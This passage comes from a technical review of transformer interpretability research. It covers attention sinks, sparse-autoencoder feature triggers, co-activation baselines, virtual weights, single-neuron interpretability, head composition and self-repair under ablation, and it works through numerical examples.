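Gating can also change what the remaining sinks do. When Fesser and colleagues trained a vision transformer with gates like those of Qiu and colleagues, sinks with near-zero value vectors fell from 0.25 per image to none, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. A strong sink in a gated model may therefore indicate an active head. For language models, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that the evidence on gating covers texts of up to 128,000 tokens and an architecture different from those now in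 use.

Some recent models have a learned sink parameter instead of a gate. The softmax gives this parameter a share of the attention weight, but it has no value vector, so the weights on the tokens can sum to much less than one. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) estimates how active a head is from the weight on this parameter, from the gate in gated models, and from the weight on the first token in models with neither. None of these measures is fully reliable. In DeepSeek-V4, the first token can receive substantial attention despite the sink parameter, and in gated models, tokens may also turn heads off in ways the gate doesn't reflect. The paper suggests looking for any token with a high attention weight and a short value vector.

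## When neurons and features fire, and which fire together

A neuron or feature in an MLP layer is off whenever its input is below its threshold, while an attention head needs a sink or a gate to turn off. The weights fix the direction and threshold of each neuron or feature, so whether it fires depends on the residual-stream vector that the prompt produces.

### Reaching the threshold

The features of Ameisen and colleagues use an activation function called JumpReLU. If w is a feature's input direction and θ is its threshold,

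h = w · x

a = h if h > θ, and 0 otherwise

With a threshold of θ = 3, an h of 2.9 gives an activation of 0 and an h of 3.1 gives 3.1. Few features exceed their threshold on any one token. On average, 88 of 10 million features were active per token in the 18-layer test model, and 235 of 30 million in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Since x is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote, h is also a sum, and several contributions together can reach a threshold that none would reach alone. Suppose a feature for river banks has θ = 3. The embedding of "bank" contributes 2, and a head that attends to "river" earlier in the sentence contributes 1.5, so the feature fires with an activation of 3.5. In a sentence about loans, the head contributes nothing and h stays at 2, so the feature does not fire. If the embedding contributed 4 instead, "bank" would trigger the feature in almost any sentence. The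 size of these contributions alone can therefore determine whether a feature responds to a token or to a context.

### Token triggers and context triggers

A few words can be enough to trigger a feature whose label suggests that it responds to something abstract. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that other researchers' selection methods would label as reasoning features. For each of 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they compared activations on worked solutions and ordinary web text, and kept the 100 features that differed most. The models were two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

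For 30% to 78% of features, depending on the combination, the 30 tokens on which the feature had the highest mean activation accounted for more than half of its total activation. In the smaller Gemma 3 model, features in the middle layers relied less on particular tokens than those in early or late layers.

These percentages describe features that Ma and colleagues chose because they separate two kinds of text, so they may not hold for features in general. The measure also can't show that the tokens alone are enough to make a feature fire. A feature that fires on "is", but only inside definitions, has a concentration of 100% even though it depends on context. Any feature that fires at no more than 30 positions in the whole sample also has a concentration of 100%, whatever makes it fire.

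In a second test, Ma and colleagues examined whether a feature's strongest tokens are sufficient to activate it. They inserted a few of these tokens or short phrases into ordinary text and measured the rise in the feature's peak activation as Cohen's d (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation). The rise was at least 0.2, conventionally a small effect, for 45% to 90% of the features, and at least 0.8, a large effect, for 23% to 66%. They tried several ways of inserting the tokens and counted the strongest effect, which raises these percentages somewhat. In two older Gemma 2 models, only 1% to 8% of features showed a large effect.

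The two tests often disagree:

| Model and layer | Reasoning text | Features with over half their activation on 30 tokens | Features that respond to inserted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 17 | Hard mathematics | 32% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 17 | General questions | 63% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | Hard mathematics | 30% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | General questions | 73% | 56% |

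Only the insertion test identifies a token trigger in the sense of the "bank" example. A feature that any of two hundred mathematical words can trigger has a low concentration, even though inserting one of those words activates it. Inserting "is" may not activate the feature that fires on "is" inside definitions, despite that feature's high concentration.

For features that did not respond to inserted tokens, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each one detected. Gemini then wrote counterexamples: texts without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. It found such counterexamples for all 248 features tested. Many of the features responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given", so a context trigger can be almost as superficial as a token trigger. Ma and colleagues point out that the models could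 still represent reasoning across many features at once.

They also give a reason why sparse autoencoders might favour cues of this kind. Suppose reasoning text always contains a cue such as "wait", which lies along one direction, while the text's other distinguishing properties vary over many directions. In their simplified model, the sparsity penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every feature's activation and sets activations below that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.5, a cue of strength 2 keeps an activation of 1.5. A component of the same total length spread evenly over 100 directions has a strength of 0.2 in each, so the penalty removes all of it.

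### Co-activation and its chance level

Two units co-activate when both are active on the same token. The simplest baseline for how often this would happen by chance is the product of their separate activation rates, which assumes the units are independent.

Suppose feature A fires on 1% of tokens and feature B on 2%. If they fired independently, both would fire on 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 of tokens, or 200 per million. If we observe 2,000 per million, ten times as many, we might conclude that the model connects the two features.

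But suppose that both fire only in computer code, which makes up 10% of the text. To reach their overall rates, A must fire on 10% of code tokens and B on 20%. If they are independent within code, they fire together on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of code tokens, which is 2,000 of the 100,000 code tokens in a million tokens of text. The shared domain then accounts for the entire excess, because within code, B is equally likely to fire whether or not A does.

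The same reasoning works for any division of text into domains. If domain d makes up a share q_d of the text, and A and B fire there independently at rates a_d and b_d, then

joint rate − p_A p_B = Σ_d q_d (a_d − p_A)(b_d − p_B)

where p_A and p_B are the overall rates. The right-hand side is the covariance of the two rates across domains. It is positive whenever the features tend to be frequent in the same domains, even if neither has any influence on the other.

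A fairer chance level is therefore Σ_d q_d a_d b_d, which assumes that the features are independent only within each kind of text. It depends on how finely we divide the text. Code, for example, contains comments, strings and brackets, and two features that are independent within each of these could still be associated within code as a whole. Researchers can also estimate the chance level by shuffling one feature's activations among texts of the same kind. Even if A and B fire together more often than chance by all these measures, this doesn't show that A activates B, because a single token, such as an opening bracket, may trigger both.

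Some groups of features share a domain. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, describe earlier work in which features that fired together formed "lobes" for subjects such as Python programming, biomedical vocabulary and French. In their own study, they grouped 2,048 GPT-2 Small features by which tokens appeared together near strong activations. Some of the groups corresponded to code-like patterns or particular scripts. Grouping features by token counts alone matched broad token types better, putting 85% of features in a group of their own type, compared with 76% for the first method. However, this comparison is biased towards token counts, because they were also used to assign each feature's type.

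For very sparse features, firing together more often than chance means little. With 235 of 30 million features active per token, the average Haiku feature fires on about eight tokens per million. Two such features would fire together by chance about once in 16 billion tokens, so a single joint firing in an ordinary sample far exceeds the chance rate. Yet some such pairs have to occur, because 235 active features form 27,495 pairs on every token, and many of these pairs will look remarkable on their own.

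The chance level is also much higher if co-activation means firing anywhere in the same prompt. In a 64-token prompt, a feature A that fires independently on 1% of tokens has a 47% chance of firing at least once, and a feature B that fires on 2% has a 73% chance. Both would therefore fire in about a third of prompts by chance, although they would fire on the same token only once in 5,000 tokens.

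### Fixed weights and interference

Co-activation ignores the model's weights, and the weights ignore co-activation. Transcoders allow researchers to combine the two. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, which build on the method of Dunefsky and colleagues, the contribution of a source feature i to the h of a target feature j is

contribution = a_i × V_ij

The activation a_i depends on the prompt. The weight V_ij measures how strongly the source's output direction overlaps with the target's input direction. If the connection runs straight through the residual stream at one position, V_ij is the same for every prompt, apart from the rescaling before each layer. A connection between two positions also passes through attention heads, so its weight includes their attention patterns and changes with the prompt.

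Ameisen and colleagues call V_ij a virtual weight, because no single parameter in the model holds it. A table of virtual weights would in principle describe how features affect each other on all prompts, but interference makes the table hard to interpret. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so almost every pair of directions overlaps to some extent. Two features that never fire together can still have a large virtual weight between them, but that weight has no effect on what the model does.

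In the 18-layer model, one feature promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. To remove such connections, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by how much the source is typically active when the target is. The expected residual attribution is

ERA_ij = E[1(a_j > 0) a_i] × V_ij

Here E is the average over all tokens in a dataset, and 1(a_j > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. Weak activations often have no clear meaning, so a second version gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active. This is the target-weighted expected residual attribution:

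TWERA_ij = (E[a_j a_i] / E[a_j]) × V_ij

Let B from the code example be the target, and let A and two invented features, C and D, be possible sources. Each source has an activation of 4 when it fires, and B has an activation of 1.

| Source | Virtual weight to B | Joint firings per million tokens | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2,000 | 0.004 | 0.2 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.05 | 20,000 | 0.004 | 0.2 |

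C has the largest virtual weight but never fires with B, so both corrections remove it. A's virtual weight is ten times as large as D's, but the two end up equal because D is active every time B fires.

Reordering the game feature's connections by TWERA brought many more interpretable ones to the top. It kept the most sensible connections from the raw list, including one to a feature for ultimate frisbee, and removed many unrelated ones. But, as happened to D, it also ranked some connections highly despite their extremely small virtual weights. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the correction does more than remove interference, since it relies heavily on co-activation and changes which connections count as important.

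Both corrections use the raw co-activation rate rather than the excess over chance, so a shared domain can raise them. ERA also depends on the mix of texts. If code made up 20% of the dataset instead of 10%, A and B would fire together twice as often, and A's ERA would double. Its TWERA would stay at 0.2, because B would also fire twice as often. Neither measure handles inhibition well. If A reliably pushes B below its threshold, the two never fire together, and both corrections set their connection to zero as if it were interference, even though it is strong and genuine.

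The alternative is to restrict the features to a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues ran 10,000 addition prompts, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only features active on at least ten. In the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features, and most of the virtual weights between them made sense without any correction. For example, features for particular numbers fed into "lookup table" features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. That feature promoted answers ending in 5. The prompts differ only in the two numbers, so the choice of domain can't explain why two features fire together. However, the resulting map covers only addition.

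### Grouping features by their responses to probe prompts

Deliberately chosen prompts also help show what a feature responds to. In *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi (2025) starts from the graph for a single prompt, then measures its features on a handful of related prompts, or probes, that keep the sentence structure but change the content. A feature that fires on "Texas" in every probe that contains the word probably detects the name, while one that fires on "is" just before the answer may help produce it.

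The method records a cross-prompt activation signature for each feature. This includes the token on which the feature peaks in each probe, how closely its activations match those on the original prompt, and how concentrated they are on a few tokens. Fixed rules then sort features into groups:

- Features for a particular word peak on the same token in at least 80% of probes.
- Features for a concept peak on several related content words.
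- Relationship features are active across much of a phrase that links two concepts.
- "Say X" features peak mostly on function words such as "is", sit in layer 7 or later, and promote a particular output.

On five prompts given to Gemma-2-2B, groups of features formed by rules were more consistent than groups formed from the features' geometry. Features in the same rule-based group had an activation-pattern similarity of 0.76, against 0.13 for the geometric groups, and their peak tokens agreed more often (0.43 against 0.18). The comparison is partly circular, because the rules use peak tokens and the shape of the activations to form the groups.

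Birardi then replaced one entity in a prompt with another, for example turning a question about the capital of Texas into one about California. Early-layer features, whose mean layer was 6.3, carried over to the new prompt at a rate of 64%. "Say X" features, whose mean layer was 16.4, were more specific to one answer. This is consistent with early layers preparing general information and later ones selecting an output, but the rules had already excluded "say X" features from the first layers. The rules also rely on lists of English function words and failed to produce valid groups for a French prompt about the opposite of "petit".

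These observations show which features fired but don't test what the features do. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo then made 45,596 entity-swap interventions with features of the same model. The feature groups steered the model's output as their labels predicted in all four factual domains tested. This is causal evidence for the labels, although individual interventions can fail in a domain that passes as a whole.

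### Features that massive activations create

Some features fire together because of how the autoencoder was trained. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to massive activations, the very large values in a few coordinates that help models form attention sinks. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the residual stream lay along a single direction, the first principal component.

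The autoencoders keep the 64 largest feature activations on each token and set the rest to zero. This limits how many features fire but not how strongly, so an autoencoder can reconstruct the same direction equally well with many different combinations of features. For example, suppose the massive activation is the vector (10, 0). One feature with direction (1, 0) and activation 10 reproduces it. Two features with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each with an activation of about 7.1, also reproduce it, because their contributions of (5, 5) and (5, −5) add up to (10, 0).

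The two features in the second solution always fire together, far above chance, but they do not correspond to two things in the model. Removing one of them does great damage because it leaves an uncancelled 5 or −5. Delisle and Tan tested this in four models by removing only the part of each important feature that lies outside the massive direction. This did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature.

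A feature that exists only because of how one autoencoder divided a direction shouldn't reappear when training starts from different random values. In the five worst-affected models, Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing them increased the model's loss. On average, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no close match in another run, depending on the model. Among 50 features chosen at random, 19 to 27 had no match. The features that seemed most important were therefore less reproducible than the randomly chosen ones, which matters because researchers often use such rankings to choose which features to study.

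Explained variance, the usual measure of an autoencoder's quality, can be high even when the autoencoder reconstructs activations poorly outside the massive direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the reconstruction explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside that direction.

To fix this, Delisle and Tan subtract the massive direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that reappeared in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Penalising the size of the activations also worked in GPT-2, raising the share from 6.4% to 94.9%. In the example above, such a penalty favours the single feature because its activation of 10 is less than the pair's combined 14.1. Two Gemma 2 models, in which the massive direction was less dominant, did not have this problem among their top-ranked features.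 But even after the correction, only 44% to 68% of each model's features reappeared, so other causes of instability remain.

### What single neurons do

Neurons are part of the model, so they can't vary between runs of an autoencoder. Anthropic (2023) rejected them as a natural unit for human understanding because many are polysemantic, but several studies in late 2026 reopened the question.

Cammarata estimates that in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that responds to one thing with positive activations and to another with negative ones counts as two poles with one job each. The percentages also depend on how weak an activation one is willing to count. For example, one neuron responds to the Titanic,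 but its weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. Whether that is one job or several depends partly on how one defines a job, and Cammarata presents the numbers as a rough guide.

Cammarata proposes that recursive generalization explains many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated patterns. In this process, a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect a neighbouring one during training. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron's top examples might find the combination arbitrary.

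Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how many neurons matter on a given token. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, whose MLP layers are divided into many blocks, or experts. The model uses only a few experts for each token. Within those experts, they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, chosen anew for each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations in the top or bottom 3% of its range.

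Despite this result, many neurons may still be at work. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to stay within the same 2.9% increase. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. An explanation of what a bigger model does on one token therefore has to cover more neurons, though a smaller share of the total.

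Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. As with the rules for attention features, random text makes this an easy test. In a harder test, the judge model predicted a neuron's activation token by token where the neuron was strongly active. Replacing the real activations with these predictions undid some of the damage from removing the neuron, 73% of the most that such a replacement could undo.

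In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) study what a neuron adds to the output rather than what makes it fire. They call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because the context only scales what it writes. They find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. This is compatible with neurons firing on unrelated texts. For example, the "John" neuron writes the same name in both of its contexts, but an automated description based on the texts that activate it did not mention "John". The vector need not promote a word, since some neurons write directions that switch attention heads off.

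In Part 1, Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represented related concepts. So being able to interpret individual neurons doesn't imply that a single neuron holds a fact.

The evidence on whether neurons are as useful as learned features is mixed. Unlike Arora and colleagues, Ameisen and colleagues found that learned features did substantially better than neurons on every measure, including interpretability. But in their comparison they set every neuron activation below a threshold to zero, which would discard the negative activations that gated neurons such as the "John" neuron can act through.

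*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests that both sides could be partly right. It argues that models compress many concepts into the residual stream, which has limited space, but not into MLP neurons, where the resulting noise would do too much harm. If so, individual neurons could be easy to interpret, but the virtual weights between them could still contain interference because neurons communicate through the residual stream.

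Other researchers doubt that finding neurons with one main job explains much about a model. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. That figure could be right even if most neurons do have one main job, because a list of what each neuron responds to does not explain how the model combines them.

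The choice of prompts also limits what researchers can learn about a neuron. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate how models behave in untested situations. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that fires for Colorado and, rarely, for tornadoes. In a sample without tornadoes, it would have seemed to respond only to Colorado.

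## How one component's activity depends on another's

Most of what a head or neuron responds to comes from earlier heads and neurons, because the residual stream adds together their outputs. To measure how much a later component depends on an earlier one, researchers can change the earlier one's output and observe the later one. They must also choose which other parts of the model can react to the change, and this choice can determine whether they find a large effect or none.

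### Queries, keys and values

An earlier component can affect a later attention head by three routes, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition:

- Through the query: what the component writes at the query-side position changes where the head attends from there.
- Through a key: what it writes at a key-side position changes how much attention that position receives.
- Through a value: what it writes at a key-side position changes what the head copies from there.

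In the induction circuit, where the text is A B … A, the previous-token head affects the induction head mainly through the keys, because its output gives B a key that matches the query at the second A.

In the simplest version, the induction head's query comes from the embedding of the second A, so it doesn't depend on an earlier head. Elhage and colleagues note that models that add position vectors to the residual stream can also use a second algorithm. An earlier head can attend from the second A to the first and copy the first A's position, and the induction head can then form a query for the position after it.

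The induction head's value at B comes mainly from B's own embedding. But the residual stream at B also contains information about A, written there by the previous-token head, and the induction head can copy some of it. In this way, the two heads act as one "virtual" head that carries information from the first A to the second through B. The virtual head's attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV circuit is the product of their OV circuits.

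Elhage and colleagues tested V-composition, in which one head's output feeds into another's values, in a two-layer model. They recorded the attention patterns, then ran the model again with those patterns fixed and kept the heads from receiving each other's outputs. This removed only V-composition and had little effect on the loss. They also estimated composition from the weights by comparing the size of the product of two heads' matrices with the sizes of the matrices themselves. At first, only a previous-token head seemed to compose with the induction heads. After fixing a bug, they found that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

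The indirect-object circuit uses all three routes. Previous-token heads affect the keys of induction heads, induction and duplicate-token heads affect the values of S-inhibition heads, and S-inhibition heads affect the queries of name movers.

### Frozen and recomputed attention

Analyses of dependence differ in what they hold at its value from the normal run:

| Analysis | Held fixed | Free to change |
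|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | All other components | Only the component's own contribution to the logits |
| Path patching | Everything outside a chosen route | Components along that route |
| Frozen attention | All attention patterns | Value vectors and, unless also frozen, neurons |
| Total effect (ordinary ablation) | Nothing | Every later component |

When attention patterns are frozen, an attention layer is a linear function of the residual stream. The combined effect of two changes to the stream is then the sum of their separate effects, and researchers can trace contributions through many heads at once. However, freezing the patterns leaves out every effect that one component has on another through its queries or keys.

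Suppose an induction head can attend to ten positions, one of which holds the token B. Full attention to B would add 10 to B's logit, all of it from B's own embedding. The other nine positions have attention scores of 0 and add nothing to B's logit. Two earlier heads each add 4 to B's attention score through its key, so the score is 8 and B's attention weight is e⁸/(e⁸ + 9) ≈ 0.997.

| Earlier heads removed | Logit added, pattern frozen | Logit added, pattern recomputed |
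|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9.97 | 9.97 |
| One | 9.97 | 8.58 |
| Both | 9.97 | 1.00 |

The two earlier heads appear irrelevant when the attention pattern is frozen. When the pattern is recomputed, removing one head worsens the result by 1.4, while removing both worsens it by 9.0, more than three times the sum of the separate effects. This is because the softmax was close to its maximum, so either head alone was nearly enough. No other head changed its function to compensate.

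Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that when activation patching estimates a component's effect, the estimate includes how much that effect depends on the state of other components. In the indirect-object circuit, this hides some components and exaggerates the effects of others.

Gradients, which estimate the effect of a very small change, can also miss a dependence. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that the gradient with respect to an attention score can be close to zero even when the attention weights matter. If the attended positions have similar value vectors, lowering one score moves attention to another position that supplies similar content, so the output changes little.

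Freezing attention patterns can therefore hide what a researcher wants to explain. Kamath and colleagues report that this made Anthropic's earlier graphs useless on many prompts.

### Tracing contributions to queries and keys

UNPACK, a method introduced in *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026), treats the attention weights and neuron activations recorded from one run as constants, but also traces credit through queries and keys. It starts from the predicted token's logit and divides the credit for it among the components that contributed. It then divides each component's credit among the earlier components that supplied its input, and repeats this back to the embeddings. At an attention head, the query, key and value routes each receive a third of the credit.

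In the example above, each of the two earlier heads would get half of the key-side credit, because each supplied 4 of the 8 points. This split correctly describes how the score arose, but it doesn't predict that removing one head causes a drop of 1.4 and removing both causes a drop of 9.0.

Chen and colleagues measure how strongly a component affects a later head's attention by taking the standard deviation, across positions, of what the component adds to the attention scores. A component that adds the same amount to every score gets zero, since it can't change the attention weights. For MLP layers, they use the length of the vector that the component adds to the neurons' inputs.

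They checked these interaction scores against ablation in five Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each component tested, they subtracted its output from the inputs of all later attention layers, or of all later MLP layers, and measured the rise in perplexity. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the score and the rise in perplexity averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs, depending on the model.

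These correlations concern a component's total influence on all later layers of one type, so they don't validate any single connection. Chen and colleagues also tested only five components per layer, chosen to cover the range of scores, and components with very different scores are easier to rank than those with similar scores.

The indirect-object circuit provides a test of single connections. On 100 prompts, S-inhibition heads always appeared among the heads contributing to the name movers' queries, with a median rank of 1. They appeared among the contributors to the keys 48% of the time, with a median rank of 10. The method also found previous-token heads in the keys of induction heads and duplicate-token heads in the values of S-inhibition heads, as Wang and colleagues had established by path patching. Duplicate-token heads also ranked first among the contributors to the induction heads'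 queries. That would fit the second induction algorithm, though a ranking can't show that the model uses it.

Those rankings leave out layer 0, whose heads received a lot of credit on every prompt. Chen and colleagues compared the prompts with controls in which no name repeats. Components of the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the controls, while layer-0 components hardly changed. The layer-0 heads acted much like a constant, contributing to the output regardless of the task. A single run can't show whether a component's contribution depends on the task, and some tasks have no suitable control prompt.

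### Heads that activate particular neurons

A neuron depends on earlier heads in a simpler way, because its input is a sum. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied neurons whose output vectors promote one token. They measured how much a head activates such a neuron by taking the dot product of the head's output and the neuron's input vector. They counted a head as active if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average.

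Researchers studying GPT-2 Large collected the 20 prompts that most activated each neuron and looked for heads that were active on only some of them. One head activated the neuron for "as" in phrases such as "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". For the "number" neuron, one head activated it in rankings ("debuted at number one") and another in identification ("passport number"). Different heads can therefore make the same neuron respond in different contexts.

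GPT-4 wrote explanations of when each head was active, then used them to classify new prompts. The average score was 0.575, and guessing would give 0.5, so most explanations were of little use for prediction. GPT-4 did badly on heads that responded to repeated phrases because each prompt repeated a different phrase.

When Neo and colleagues zeroed the heads, the probability of the neuron's token fell more on prompts where the head had been active, but the fall was small. They suggest that similar heads were active in the same contexts, or that backup heads took over.

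The neuron's threshold can also separate contribution from effect. In the earlier "bank" example, a head supplies 1.5 of an input of 3.5, and the threshold is 3. The head's share is 43%, but without it the neuron is off. If the rest of the input were 4 instead of 2, removing the same 1.5 would lower the activation by only 27%. (Neurons can affect heads too, as the attention deactivation neurons do.)

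### Self-repair

When researchers ablate a component, later components often change in ways that partly make up for the loss. This is called self-repair, and it makes the measured effect of the ablation smaller than the component's contribution in the normal run. Wang and colleagues saw it in the name movers in 2022, and *The Hydra Effect* later reported it in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from DeepMind, on 1,209 prompts about facts.

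The DeepMind researchers replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured the direct effect of every later layer. When they ablated an attention layer this way, a later one sometimes contributed much more to the right answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and which Wang and colleagues had suspected was the cause.

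Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Some heads in Pythia-1B showed self-repair over a million tokens, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

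Some of the self-repair, possibly 30%, came from the final rescaling rather than from other heads or neurons. The rescaling divides the residual stream by its length, and removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so what remains is amplified. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the rescaling amplifies the rest by 2%. Removing the head changes the logit to 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69. It falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, which gives self-repair of 0.19. Another part came from small sets of neurons that normally cancel what earlier components wrote, and these sets differed between prompts. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

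Attention patterns can compensate as well. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to edit fewer than half as many heads when they froze the other heads' patterns. They suspect that later heads start attending to a token when earlier ones stop, but they did not trace which heads do so.

### Backups and counterweights

Two different mechanisms can produce the same repair, as a toy model in *The Hydra Effect* shows. Let the output be y = x + f, where x is an early component and f a later one that responds to it:

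| | Normal run | x set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | x = 3, f = −3, y = 0 | f = 0, y = 0 |
| Backup | x = 3, f = 0, y = 3 | f = 3, y = 3 |

In both cases, f rises by 3 when x is ablated, and the ablation has no total effect. The eraser was already responding to x in the normal run, but the backup was inactive until x was ablated.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for backup heads by ablating each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of heads. Ablating a backup should have a larger effect the second time. In their test on GPT-2 Small, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the combined contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding those eight at their normal outputs lowered the difference by a further 0.57, so the change in their outputs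 did support the answer.

A known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time under this method, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the method found the backups no better than chance, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

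The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. On other groups of heads, the method's rankings agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads selected by the method always completed a circuit better than random heads did, but they did better than the next-strongest induction heads in only five.

Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup head can match a useless head on every measurement of that head alone in the intact model. The real backups already contributed 0.57, so they weren't perfectly dormant. Their response grew step by step as more name movers were removed.

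Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) would expect a gradual response. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, they argue that a fixed link makes compensating components push against an earlier component all the time, and that ablation releases them rather than switching them on. They call these components counterweights.

To test this, they varied the signal in small steps instead of deleting it. They asked four models whether statements were true, and paired each statement with a version of the opposite truth value. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. If m is the midpoint between a core neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the original, then inserting the value v gives a dose of

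λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 is the normal activation, 0 is the midpoint, and −1 is the activation on the partner statement. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, a later component's contribution to the answer should follow a straight line, own + γλ, with a negative γ for a counterweight. In this invented example, own is 1 and γ is −2:

| Dose | Counterweight | Backup that switches on |
|---|---|---|
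| 1 (normal) | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |

The contributions of the counterweight and the backup both rise by 2 between the normal run and the midpoint, so an experiment with only those two doses can't distinguish them. Adding a dose of 0.5 would distinguish them, because only the counterweight's contribution has changed at that dose.

In the four models, 68 of 81 later neurons and other directions had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 passed the signal on. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each component's range. The method could test ten heads in the indirect-object circuit. Seven of them also fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights.

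This is good evidence that many compensating components respond to the earlier one in the normal run. It doesn't show how common such components are, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", and tested only one task at one token. Three of the ten heads remain unexplained.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that both mechanisms can operate together. The study removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, one at a time, from Pythia-410M. The backups' net contribution grew, while the heads that normally suppress copied tokens gradually almost stopped doing so. The study then removed the retrieval heads' outputs only from the direct inputs of selected later heads. The suppressing heads still responded, but the backups hardly did, so the backups' response to full removal must depend on other routes, such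 as those through components in between.

### Dependence in the normal run and after damage

Ablating a component gives good evidence that a later component normally depends on it if smaller changes, within the range that real prompts produce, have proportionate effects. If the later component responds only when the earlier one's activity is far outside that range, the ablation shows only how it reacts to abnormal input. Ordinary ablation tests one replacement value per run, and researchers often don't know how far that value is from normal.

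Replacing a neuron's activation with zero can be particularly misleading. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2. The dose is the factor by which an intervention multiplies the activation's deviation from that midpoint. On the true statement, setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −2, which pushes it past the value for "false". On the false statement, it gives a dose of 2, which doubles the signal that the ablation was supposed to remove.

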